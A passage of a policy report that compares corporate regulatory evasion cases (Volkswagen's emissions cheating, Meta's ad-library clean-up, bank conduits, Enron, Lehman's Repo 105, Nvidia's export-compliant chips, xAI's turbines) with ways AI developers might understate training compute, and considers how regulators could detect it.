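In about 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realized that a new diesel engine could not satisfy both American customers and stricter U.S. pollution limits. They added software that recognized a laboratory test and reduced the car's emissions only during the test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* dates the scheme from May 2006 to November 2015 and counts about 590,000 such cars sold in the United States. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

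Some engineers objected at the start, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and not to get caught, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty. DW's *Volkswagen admits guilt in US criminal charges* reported that the company admitted six supervisors had agreed to mislead regulators and customers. Many more employees must have known something, since about 40 later deleted documents. People at IAV, an outside engineering firm that helped develop the software, must have known something too, and the firm agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty.

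Researchers exposed Volkswagen's scheme by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could be as clean as American rules required. In 2013 it paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three of them. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in one case from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. Both had passed in a laboratory, but on most road routes they emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit.

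The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars in 2015, found that they still polluted too much, and refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why. In August, against instructions from superiors, an employee told a California official about the software used to cheat emissions tests. On 3 September 2015, about 16 months after the study was published, Volkswagen formally admitted using it.

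Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Buybacks, repairs, compensation for owners and penalties elsewhere have brought the total cost above €30 billion. DW noted that the criminal fine could have reached $34.1 billion, so Volkswagen paid about 8% of the maximum.

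Volkswagen also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. Under the plea agreement, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the company proposed candidates and the department made the final choice. Volkswagen could not employ the monitor for at least two years afterwards. Anthropic, by contrast, was free to offer a job to one of METR's evaluators.

American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, the engineer James Liang for 40 months and the manager Oliver Schmidt for seven years. In Germany, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence in 2023, and a court convicted four more former managers and engineers in 2025. American prosecutors have also charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing.

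### Meta cleaned up what regulators searched for

Meta's case is the most disputed, and the closest to AI because Meta is also a large AI developer. Its social networks, Facebook and Instagram, carry huge numbers of ads for fake investments and other scams. In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity.

Meta's staff estimated that worldwide verification would cost about $2 billion and could also reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%, according to a Reuters story that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. A 4.8% loss would be $7.9 billion a year, based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

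Reuters based the story on internal documents. Anyone can search Meta's advertisements in its Ad Library, and Meta staff realized that Japanese officials were using it to judge how many scams the company allowed. They worked out which words and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams they found. Staff wrote that the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, they had gone four days without finding any. Japan did not impose the rule, but Reuters did not establish that the clean-up was the reason.

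Staff then added the method to a "general global playbook" for use in other countries, including the United States. Under the playbook, staff were also to offer regulators voluntary verification and ask for time to let it work. If a government made verification compulsory anyway, they were to seek an extension.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scams from the library was not misleading, because Meta removed the same advertisements from its platforms, so users saw fewer scams. He denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation, and said that users' reports of scams had fallen by half in a year.

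Deleting a scam does help the people who would have seen it, as Stone says, but the method also made the library a poor guide to the rest of Meta's advertising. Suppose scams appear under 1,000 search terms and regulators try 50 of them. If Meta cleans up only those 50, regulators find no scams, even though the other 950 terms still lead to them. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

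Several authorities have since acted against Meta over scam advertisements in general. Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Rhode Island followed in October, alleging that Meta profits from scam ads (Stanciuc, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America does mention the Japanese searches in its suit, according to Tech Policy Press.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scams (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The finding concerns the protection of users, not the cleaning of search results. If the Commission confirms it, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

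### The three cases compared

| | Uber | Volkswagen | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Enter cities before they allowed it | Sell diesels that could not meet the limits | Avoid compulsory checks on advertisers |
| Who approved it | General counsel | At least six supervisors | Unclear; staff put it in a written playbook |
| How many knew | At least 50 | Probably dozens, plus a supplier | Unknown |
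| How long it lasted | About 3 years | About 9 years | From 2024 until at least 2025 |
| How it came out | Employees told a newspaper | Independent road tests | Reuters obtained documents |
| Could outsiders measure the truth? | Partly | Yes | Partly, from a library Meta controls |
| Cost so far | No fine in Portland; temporary trouble in London | More than €30 billion; prison sentences | Lawsuits and an EU case, mostly about scams in general |

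### Can anyone test a model on the road?

The West Virginia engineers could test Volkswagen's claims because anyone can borrow a car and drive it. The discrepancy was also so large, with emissions 20 times over the limit, that even a crude instrument would have detected it.

Outside estimates of a model's compute are much cruder, since even honest ones can differ by a factor of two. Outsiders would probably notice if a developer declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had really used 3 × 10^26, a gap about as large as the worst of Volkswagen's, but probably not if the true figure were 1.5 × 10^25. A developer trying to stay under a threshold is more likely to have the smaller gap, because it can choose how large a model to train. Outsiders also can't test a model that the developer never releases.

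Portland's airport inspections are a more realistic example for regulators to follow. The officers needed a second way to reach Uber's drivers, one that Uber's software did not control, but they did not need precise measurements. Invoices obtained directly from cloud providers could give regulators a similar independent check on compute, at least for developers that rent their chips. Without a second source, a regulator is like the Japanese officials, who judged Meta by searches that Meta could anticipate.

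Faking a compute figure would also be simpler than any of these deceptions. Uber and Volkswagen had to write software to fool inspectors, whereas a dishonest AI developer would only have to report a false number and keep its supporting records consistent with it.

### When staff treat a practice as normal

Uber's lawyers had approved Greyball, and the wider programme had a respectable purpose. Employees could use the same tool to block violent customers and city inspectors. Meta's staff wrote about their searches in ordinary memos and celebrated the results. At a conference in London in March 2025, a project manager noted with approval that people "rarely called out" the company any more. Volkswagen's engineers knew from the start that their software was improper but kept using it for nine years.

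This makes objections less likely, but it can make exposure more damaging, because people who think they are doing ordinary work write things down and share them widely. Reuters obtained documents from Meta's finance, legal, public policy and safety departments. Volkswagen's staff better understood the danger of written records. DW reported that in 2012 officials told engineers to destroy a document describing the cheating.

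An AI company would find it hard to present a false total as ordinary work, but much easier to present a reading of the counting rules that favored it. Lawyers might approve that reading in a memo, and engineers who disagreed might assume the lawyers knew better. The memo would protect the company if the reading was reasonable. But if it also recorded that the aim was to stay under the reporting threshold, it could become the best evidence against the company.

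### Did growth outweigh the penalty?

Uber was worth almost $70 billion by the time its deception became public, largely because it had grown so fast. Portland decided not to fine the company, so the city's response can't have changed whether the deception was worthwhile.

Meta's staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, according to a Reuters story reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and staff concluded in one document that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach, and denied that its policy was to act only when forced.

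Taiwan told Meta that it would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's internal figures imply that it sold about $1.9 billion of advertising a year there, so about 10,600 fines would have consumed all of that revenue. Staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta hurried to verify its advertisers. It did so mainly because of the threat, since Taiwan fined it only about $590,000 in 2025.

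A fine for each violation would deter AI developers less, because they train few large models. At $1 million per violation, California would need 900 violations to match the $900 million maximum EU fine in the earlier example.

Volkswagen badly underestimated its penalty. In its defense against shareholder lawsuits, it said it had expected a manageable fine because the largest comparable American case, against Hyundai and Kia in 2014, had cost those companies about $91 per car. At that rate, Volkswagen would have paid $54 million for its 590,000 cars. The $4.3 billion it agreed to pay in 2017 was 80 times as much, even before the cost of compensating owners. An AI developer has even fewer precedents to judge by, since no authority has yet punished anyone for a false compute report. Its executives could easily underestimate the penalty, especially if the first one for a lesser breach were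 small.

Uber and Meta also had far more to gain than an AI developer would by hiding a model from today's rules. Uber was protecting its expansion, and Meta was protecting billions of dollars a year. Their cases are therefore a better guide to what firms might do under a long delay or a ban than under current rules.

### The cases nobody found

This comparison includes only deceptions that were discovered, and all three are famous, so it probably makes exposure look more likely than it is. Dyck and colleagues estimate that two in three corporate frauds stay hidden. The hidden cases may also differ from the known ones. A company whose staff stayed quiet and whose product nobody could test would not appear here, and a developer that reported a false compute total could be such a company.

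Portland's inquiry suggests that some deception may go unrecorded. The bureau sent questions to 60 other agencies that regulated ride-hailing, and 17 replied. Seven of them had suspected a company of using software to obstruct their officers, and four said they had evidence. Yet the practice became public only when Uber employees described it. Seven of the 17 agencies collected data from the companies, but only two of those had any procedure for checking it.

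The diesel cases partly avoid this problem, because regulators extended road testing to other manufacturers after Volkswagen's admission. Daimler agreed to pay about $1.5 billion in 2020 to settle claims that it had cheated on emissions, and the engine maker Cummins agreed to a penalty of almost $1.7 billion in 2023. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. If regulators had investigated only Volkswagen, which researchers happened to catch, they might have concluded that it was unique. The AI Office could learn more about false compute figures by checking every large provider's training records against its suppliers' invoices than by waiting for a tip about one provider.

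## What do off-balance-sheet finance and other regulatory thresholds show about splitting?

Companies often keep the substance of an activity and change only the feature that a rule measures. Before 2007, banks kept the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars of assets while holding little capital against them. Some French firms stop hiring at 49 employees, and Nvidia redesigned chips to fit export limits. The financial cases depended on changes that cost little and that lawyers or accountants would approve. Reclassifying compute costs almost nothing, while splitting a training run across many sites is expensive, so an AI developer that followed the banks' example would be more likely to dispute what counts toward a model's compute total than to split the run.

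### How a bank could keep a risk and lose the asset

Banks lend mostly other people's money, so regulators make them fund part of each loan with capital, which is money from the bank's owners that absorbs losses. Before the financial crisis, the minimum for an ordinary business loan was about 8% of the loan.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and $8 million of capital, and wants to take on another $100 million of loans. If it holds them itself, it needs another $8 million of capital. It could instead use a conduit:

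1. The bank sets up a separate company, the conduit, which buys the new loans.
2. The conduit pays for them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, to investors such as money market funds.
3. The paper usually falls due within 30 days, and the conduit repays it by selling new paper.
4. The bank promises to repay the investors if nobody will buy the new paper.

American regulators required banks to hold full capital against a "credit guarantee", under which the bank paid whatever happened to the loans. Banks needed no capital for a "liquidity guarantee", under which they paid only if the loans were not in default, until 2004, when regulators began requiring a tenth of the usual amount. But banks defined default so that the commercial paper financing the loans almost always fell due before the loans counted as in default, so the liquidity guarantee covered nearly the same risk.

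| | All loans held by the bank | Half held by a conduit |
|---|---|---|
| Loans whose losses fall on the bank | $200 million | $200 million |
| Loans that count in full | $200 million | $100 million |
| Minimum capital | $16 million | $8.8 million |
| Loss if 5% of the total goes bad | $10 million | $10 million |
| Capital left | $6 million | −$1.2 million |

The bank with the conduit fails, although it took the same risks as the bank that survives.

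### Evidence that the capital rules were the motive

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studied almost every conduit that operated between 2001 and 2009. By July 2007, conduits had about $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored about three-quarters of it. Most of the commercial paper carried liquidity guarantees.

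Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of off-balance-sheet conduits with liquidity guarantees. Conduits with credit guarantees showed no such relationship. Those guarantees also protected investors, but they didn't reduce the capital a bank had to hold. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold as much capital for assets in conduits as for assets on their balance sheets, and Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits.

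Conduits' profits support the same conclusion. Acharya and colleagues estimated that conduits earned about 0.1% of their assets a year, and that holding full capital would have cost another 0.4%. A $100 million conduit therefore made about $100,000 a year, but would have lost about $300,000 under the ordinary rules.

In August 2007 investors stopped buying conduit paper, and banks had to honour their guarantees. Investors got all their money back on 97.5% of the paper. The banks lost an estimated $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. The first bank to need a bailout was Sachsen Landesbank, a German bank that had $1.3 billion of capital and had sponsored $12.5 billion of conduit paper.

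### Enron's outside investor

Enron used similar entities to hide its debts. Under 1990s accounting practice, a company could leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled it and supplied equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets.

In 1997 Enron set up a partnership called Chewco but could not find an outsider willing to risk the full 3%, about $11.5 million. A partnership that Enron had a stake in supplied $6.6 million of cash as security for the supposed outside money. This meant Chewco failed the test and Enron should have included it in its accounts. When this emerged in November 2001, Enron added about $700 million of debt to its 1997 accounts, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month.

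Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, accepted the arrangement and later said Enron had withheld the document describing the cash. Andersen also had a reason not to press Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000, about half for non-audit work.

The banks' conduits generally met the letter of the capital rules, which is avoidance in the terms used for compute. Enron's Chewco only appeared to meet the 3% test, and Enron crossed into evasion when it concealed where the money came from.

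### Lehman's ten-day sales

The investment bank Lehman Brothers found a way to remove assets from its balance sheet for about a week. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon. This is in effect a loan, and accountants record it as one.

In a transaction it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and treated the extra collateral as grounds for recording a sale. It did this just before the end of a quarter and used the cash to pay other debts, so both its assets and its debts looked smaller in its published accounts. Seven to ten days later, it borrowed money and bought the securities back.

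Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, investigated the practice for the court that handled Lehman's bankruptcy. The report calculates its effect on net leverage, which is roughly the bank's assets divided by its owners' capital:

| Quarter | Assets removed | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
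| First quarter of 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Second quarter of 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Valukas concluded that Lehman's Repo 105 transactions had no business purpose, because Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply against the same securities with ordinary repos. Staff knew this, and Bart McDade, who soon became Lehman's president, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" when a colleague asked him about it.

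Lehman could not find an American law firm to confirm that these were true sales. It relied on an opinion that the London firm Linklaters had written under English law for Lehman's European business, and its American units sent securities to London to use that opinion. There was no suggestion that Linklaters had broken British law, according to ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*.

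A change of 0.1 in net leverage was described as material in papers held by Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, and Repo 105 changed it by at least 1.7. Valukas found enough evidence to support a negligence claim against the firm, but did not decide whether Lehman's accounting had technically followed the rules. Ernst & Young later paid $99 million to investors and $10 million to New York State, according to Fortune's *Ernst & Young settles with NY for $10 million over Lehman auditing* (2015). The firm told Accounting Today that there had been "no findings of wrongdoing" (*Ernst & Young Will Pay $10 Million to End N.Y. Lehman Suit*).

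Repo 105 worked because outsiders saw Lehman's debts only at the end of each quarter. A developer could not copy this timing, because compute thresholds apply to a cumulative total and the developer can't remove computing operations from that total for a week.

### How accountants and regulators responded

After Enron's collapse, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, reviewed these entities. In 2003 it told companies to put an entity on their balance sheets if they bore most of its risk and reward. Conduits had stopped growing when the review began.

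Banks then sold outsiders notes that absorbed a conduit's expected losses. Because few such assets had defaulted, the notes needed to cover only about 0.1% of the conduit's assets. The banks still bore the risk of much larger losses but could leave the conduit off their balance sheets. Acharya and colleagues report that Citibank restructured conduits with about $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books.

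In July 2004 bank regulators weakened the reform further by letting banks leave conduits out of their risk-based capital calculations, even when accounting rules required banks to include them on their balance sheets. Growth resumed that year.

In 2010, after the crisis, the regulators reversed this decision in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*, published in the Federal Register. They acknowledged that banks had rescued some conduits without a contractual duty. Banks asked them to exempt conduits that mainly financed customers, but the regulators could not reliably tell these from the others. They also gave themselves the power to treat an entity as part of a bank, regardless of the accounting rules, if the bank's capital did not match its real risk.

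In 2011, FASB deleted the accounting provision that Lehman had relied on to remove up to $50 billion from its balance sheet, according to Kroll's *FASB Amends Accounting for Repurchase Agreements*. Extra collateral no longer helps a firm account for a loan as a sale.

### Why so many French firms have 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms must, for example, set up a works council with a budget and follow stricter rules on mass redundancies. France has had more than twice as many firms with 49 employees as with 50.

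Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm that pays 50 employees €40,000 each, that is €46,000 a year. Hiring the fiftieth person would then cost the firm more than twice that person's salary.

Some of the missing firms may have 50 employees after all. The economists Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later found that firms near the threshold under-report their size. From the outside, a firm that actually stays small by not hiring looks the same as one that lies about its headcount.

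The AI Office could look for a similar cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP in the compute records that many providers must keep. A cluster would be weak evidence, because only a few dozen models may be near the EU's threshold, whereas France has thousands of firms near its own. The incentive to stay below the threshold is also smaller in the EU's case, because the present duties add little to the cost of a large training run.

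France later made its threshold less abrupt. Since 2020, a firm has usually had to stay above 50 employees for five years in a row before many of the duties apply. A five-year delay would make no sense for AI models, which go out of date much sooner.

### What happened when small mergers no longer needed a report

The American merger-filing rule is a closer match for compute reporting because it requires companies to report a deal but does not make any merger illegal.

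In 2001 Congress raised the merger filing threshold from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares newly exempt deals with others. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. The paper attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the lack of scrutiny. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) questions how much this shows about harm to competition, since a merger between two small rivals may hurt nobody.

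Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* found that dialysis clinic mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement and reduced the quality of care. Requiring reports of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost about $10 million and produced benefits of roughly $2 billion.

Companies also adjust deals to fit under the threshold. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes evidence that this works and harms competition.

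This evidence suggests that developers may have reasons to avoid reporting beyond the cost of paperwork and testing. A merger filing is cheap compared with the deal, but it can lead the authorities to block the deal. A notice to the AI Office could similarly lead to an evaluation or a restriction on sales. The three American states can't block a model's release under their AI laws, so a developer there has less scrutiny to avoid.

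### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. The connection limit was 600 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia's A100 reached. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed as the A100 but connections of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

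A year later, the government dropped the connection test and limited computing speed instead, which stopped exports of both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's speed but faster memory, so it was poor for training but good for answering users' questions. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

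In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. The government changed course that August, agreeing to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200.

Nvidia published its chips' specifications and sold them openly, so this was avoidance. It earned about $17 billion in revenue from China in its 2025 financial year, so it also had far more at stake than a developer hiding a model from today's rules. Nvidia did slow its chips down, but the first limit applied to a feature that Chinese developers could manage without. The episode also shows that when an agency controls a threshold, the government can change it quickly and may raise or lower it.

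### xAI's turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI opened a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local utility could supply enough electricity, so it brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. A power plant of that size normally needs an air pollution permit, but the county health department treated the turbines as exempt because they were temporary. The department interpreted the exemption as covering turbines that stayed in one place for up to 364 days.

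The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that opposed the project, argued that no such exemption applied. In spring 2025 it photographed 35 turbines from the air, and its thermal images suggested 33 were running. xAI had applied for a permit to operate 15. The county granted that permit in July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said in a new rule that portable or temporary turbines of this kind still need permits.

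xAI had its electricity by then, and no authority seems to have fined it over the Memphis turbines. The exemption was valuable because it saved time, which is also what a developer would gain by escaping a waiting period for large models. But a hidden training run would be harder to expose. Opponents could count hot turbines from an aeroplane, whereas a data centre that is training an undeclared model looks like any other.

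### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

Splitting a loan book required contracts and some accounting, which banks could afford even though conduits earned only 0.1% a year. At that margin, even the 5% overhead assumed earlier for splitting a training run across a few large data centres would have made conduits unprofitable.

The finance cases are a better match for reclassification. Lehman did not move its securities in any way that mattered, and the banks' liquidity guarantees depended on a definition of default. A developer that exploited unclear parts of California's counting rule, such as the word "material", would likewise pay little beyond legal fees.

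A developer would have trouble finding an outside expert who could approve such a decision with much authority. Banks could turn to accountants, law firms and credit rating agencies that had assessed similar structures for years. Compute measurement has no licensed profession and no settled standard. This makes an aggressive count harder to defend, but it also means no professional body can discipline someone who approves one. Illinois's audits may create such a profession from 2028. Lehman's search for a willing law firm suggests that developers should not be free to keep looking until they find an auditor who agrees with them.

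| Case | What stayed the same | What changed | What narrowed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank conduits | The bank's risk | The owner of the loans | Counting conduits toward capital requirements, 2010 |
| Enron's Chewco | Enron's debts | The apparent source of outside money | Consolidation based on risk and reward, from 2003 |
| Repo 105 | Lehman's duty to buy the securities back | The label, from loan to sale | Removing the collateral test, 2011 |
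| French firms that under-report | The workforce | The declared headcount | Partly, a five-year delay before many duties apply |
| Small US mergers | The merger | Sometimes the deal's terms | Very little |
| Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Usefulness for training | Connection speed | A new limit on computing speed, 2023 |
| xAI's turbines | A large power plant | Its "temporary" status | A county permit, 2025, and a federal rule, 2026 |

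The EU's AI Act already has versions of several of these remedies. Its cumulative count works much like consolidation, and the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold resembles the one American bank regulators gave themselves in 2010. The Commission can also change the threshold, as the US government did with chips.

California's law combines affiliates' revenue but perhaps not their compute. This resembles bank regulators' 2004 decision to let banks count a conduit for one purpose and ignore it for another. The regulators took almost six years to correct that decision. California's legislature could correct its definition sooner, but a developer can finish a training run in a few months.
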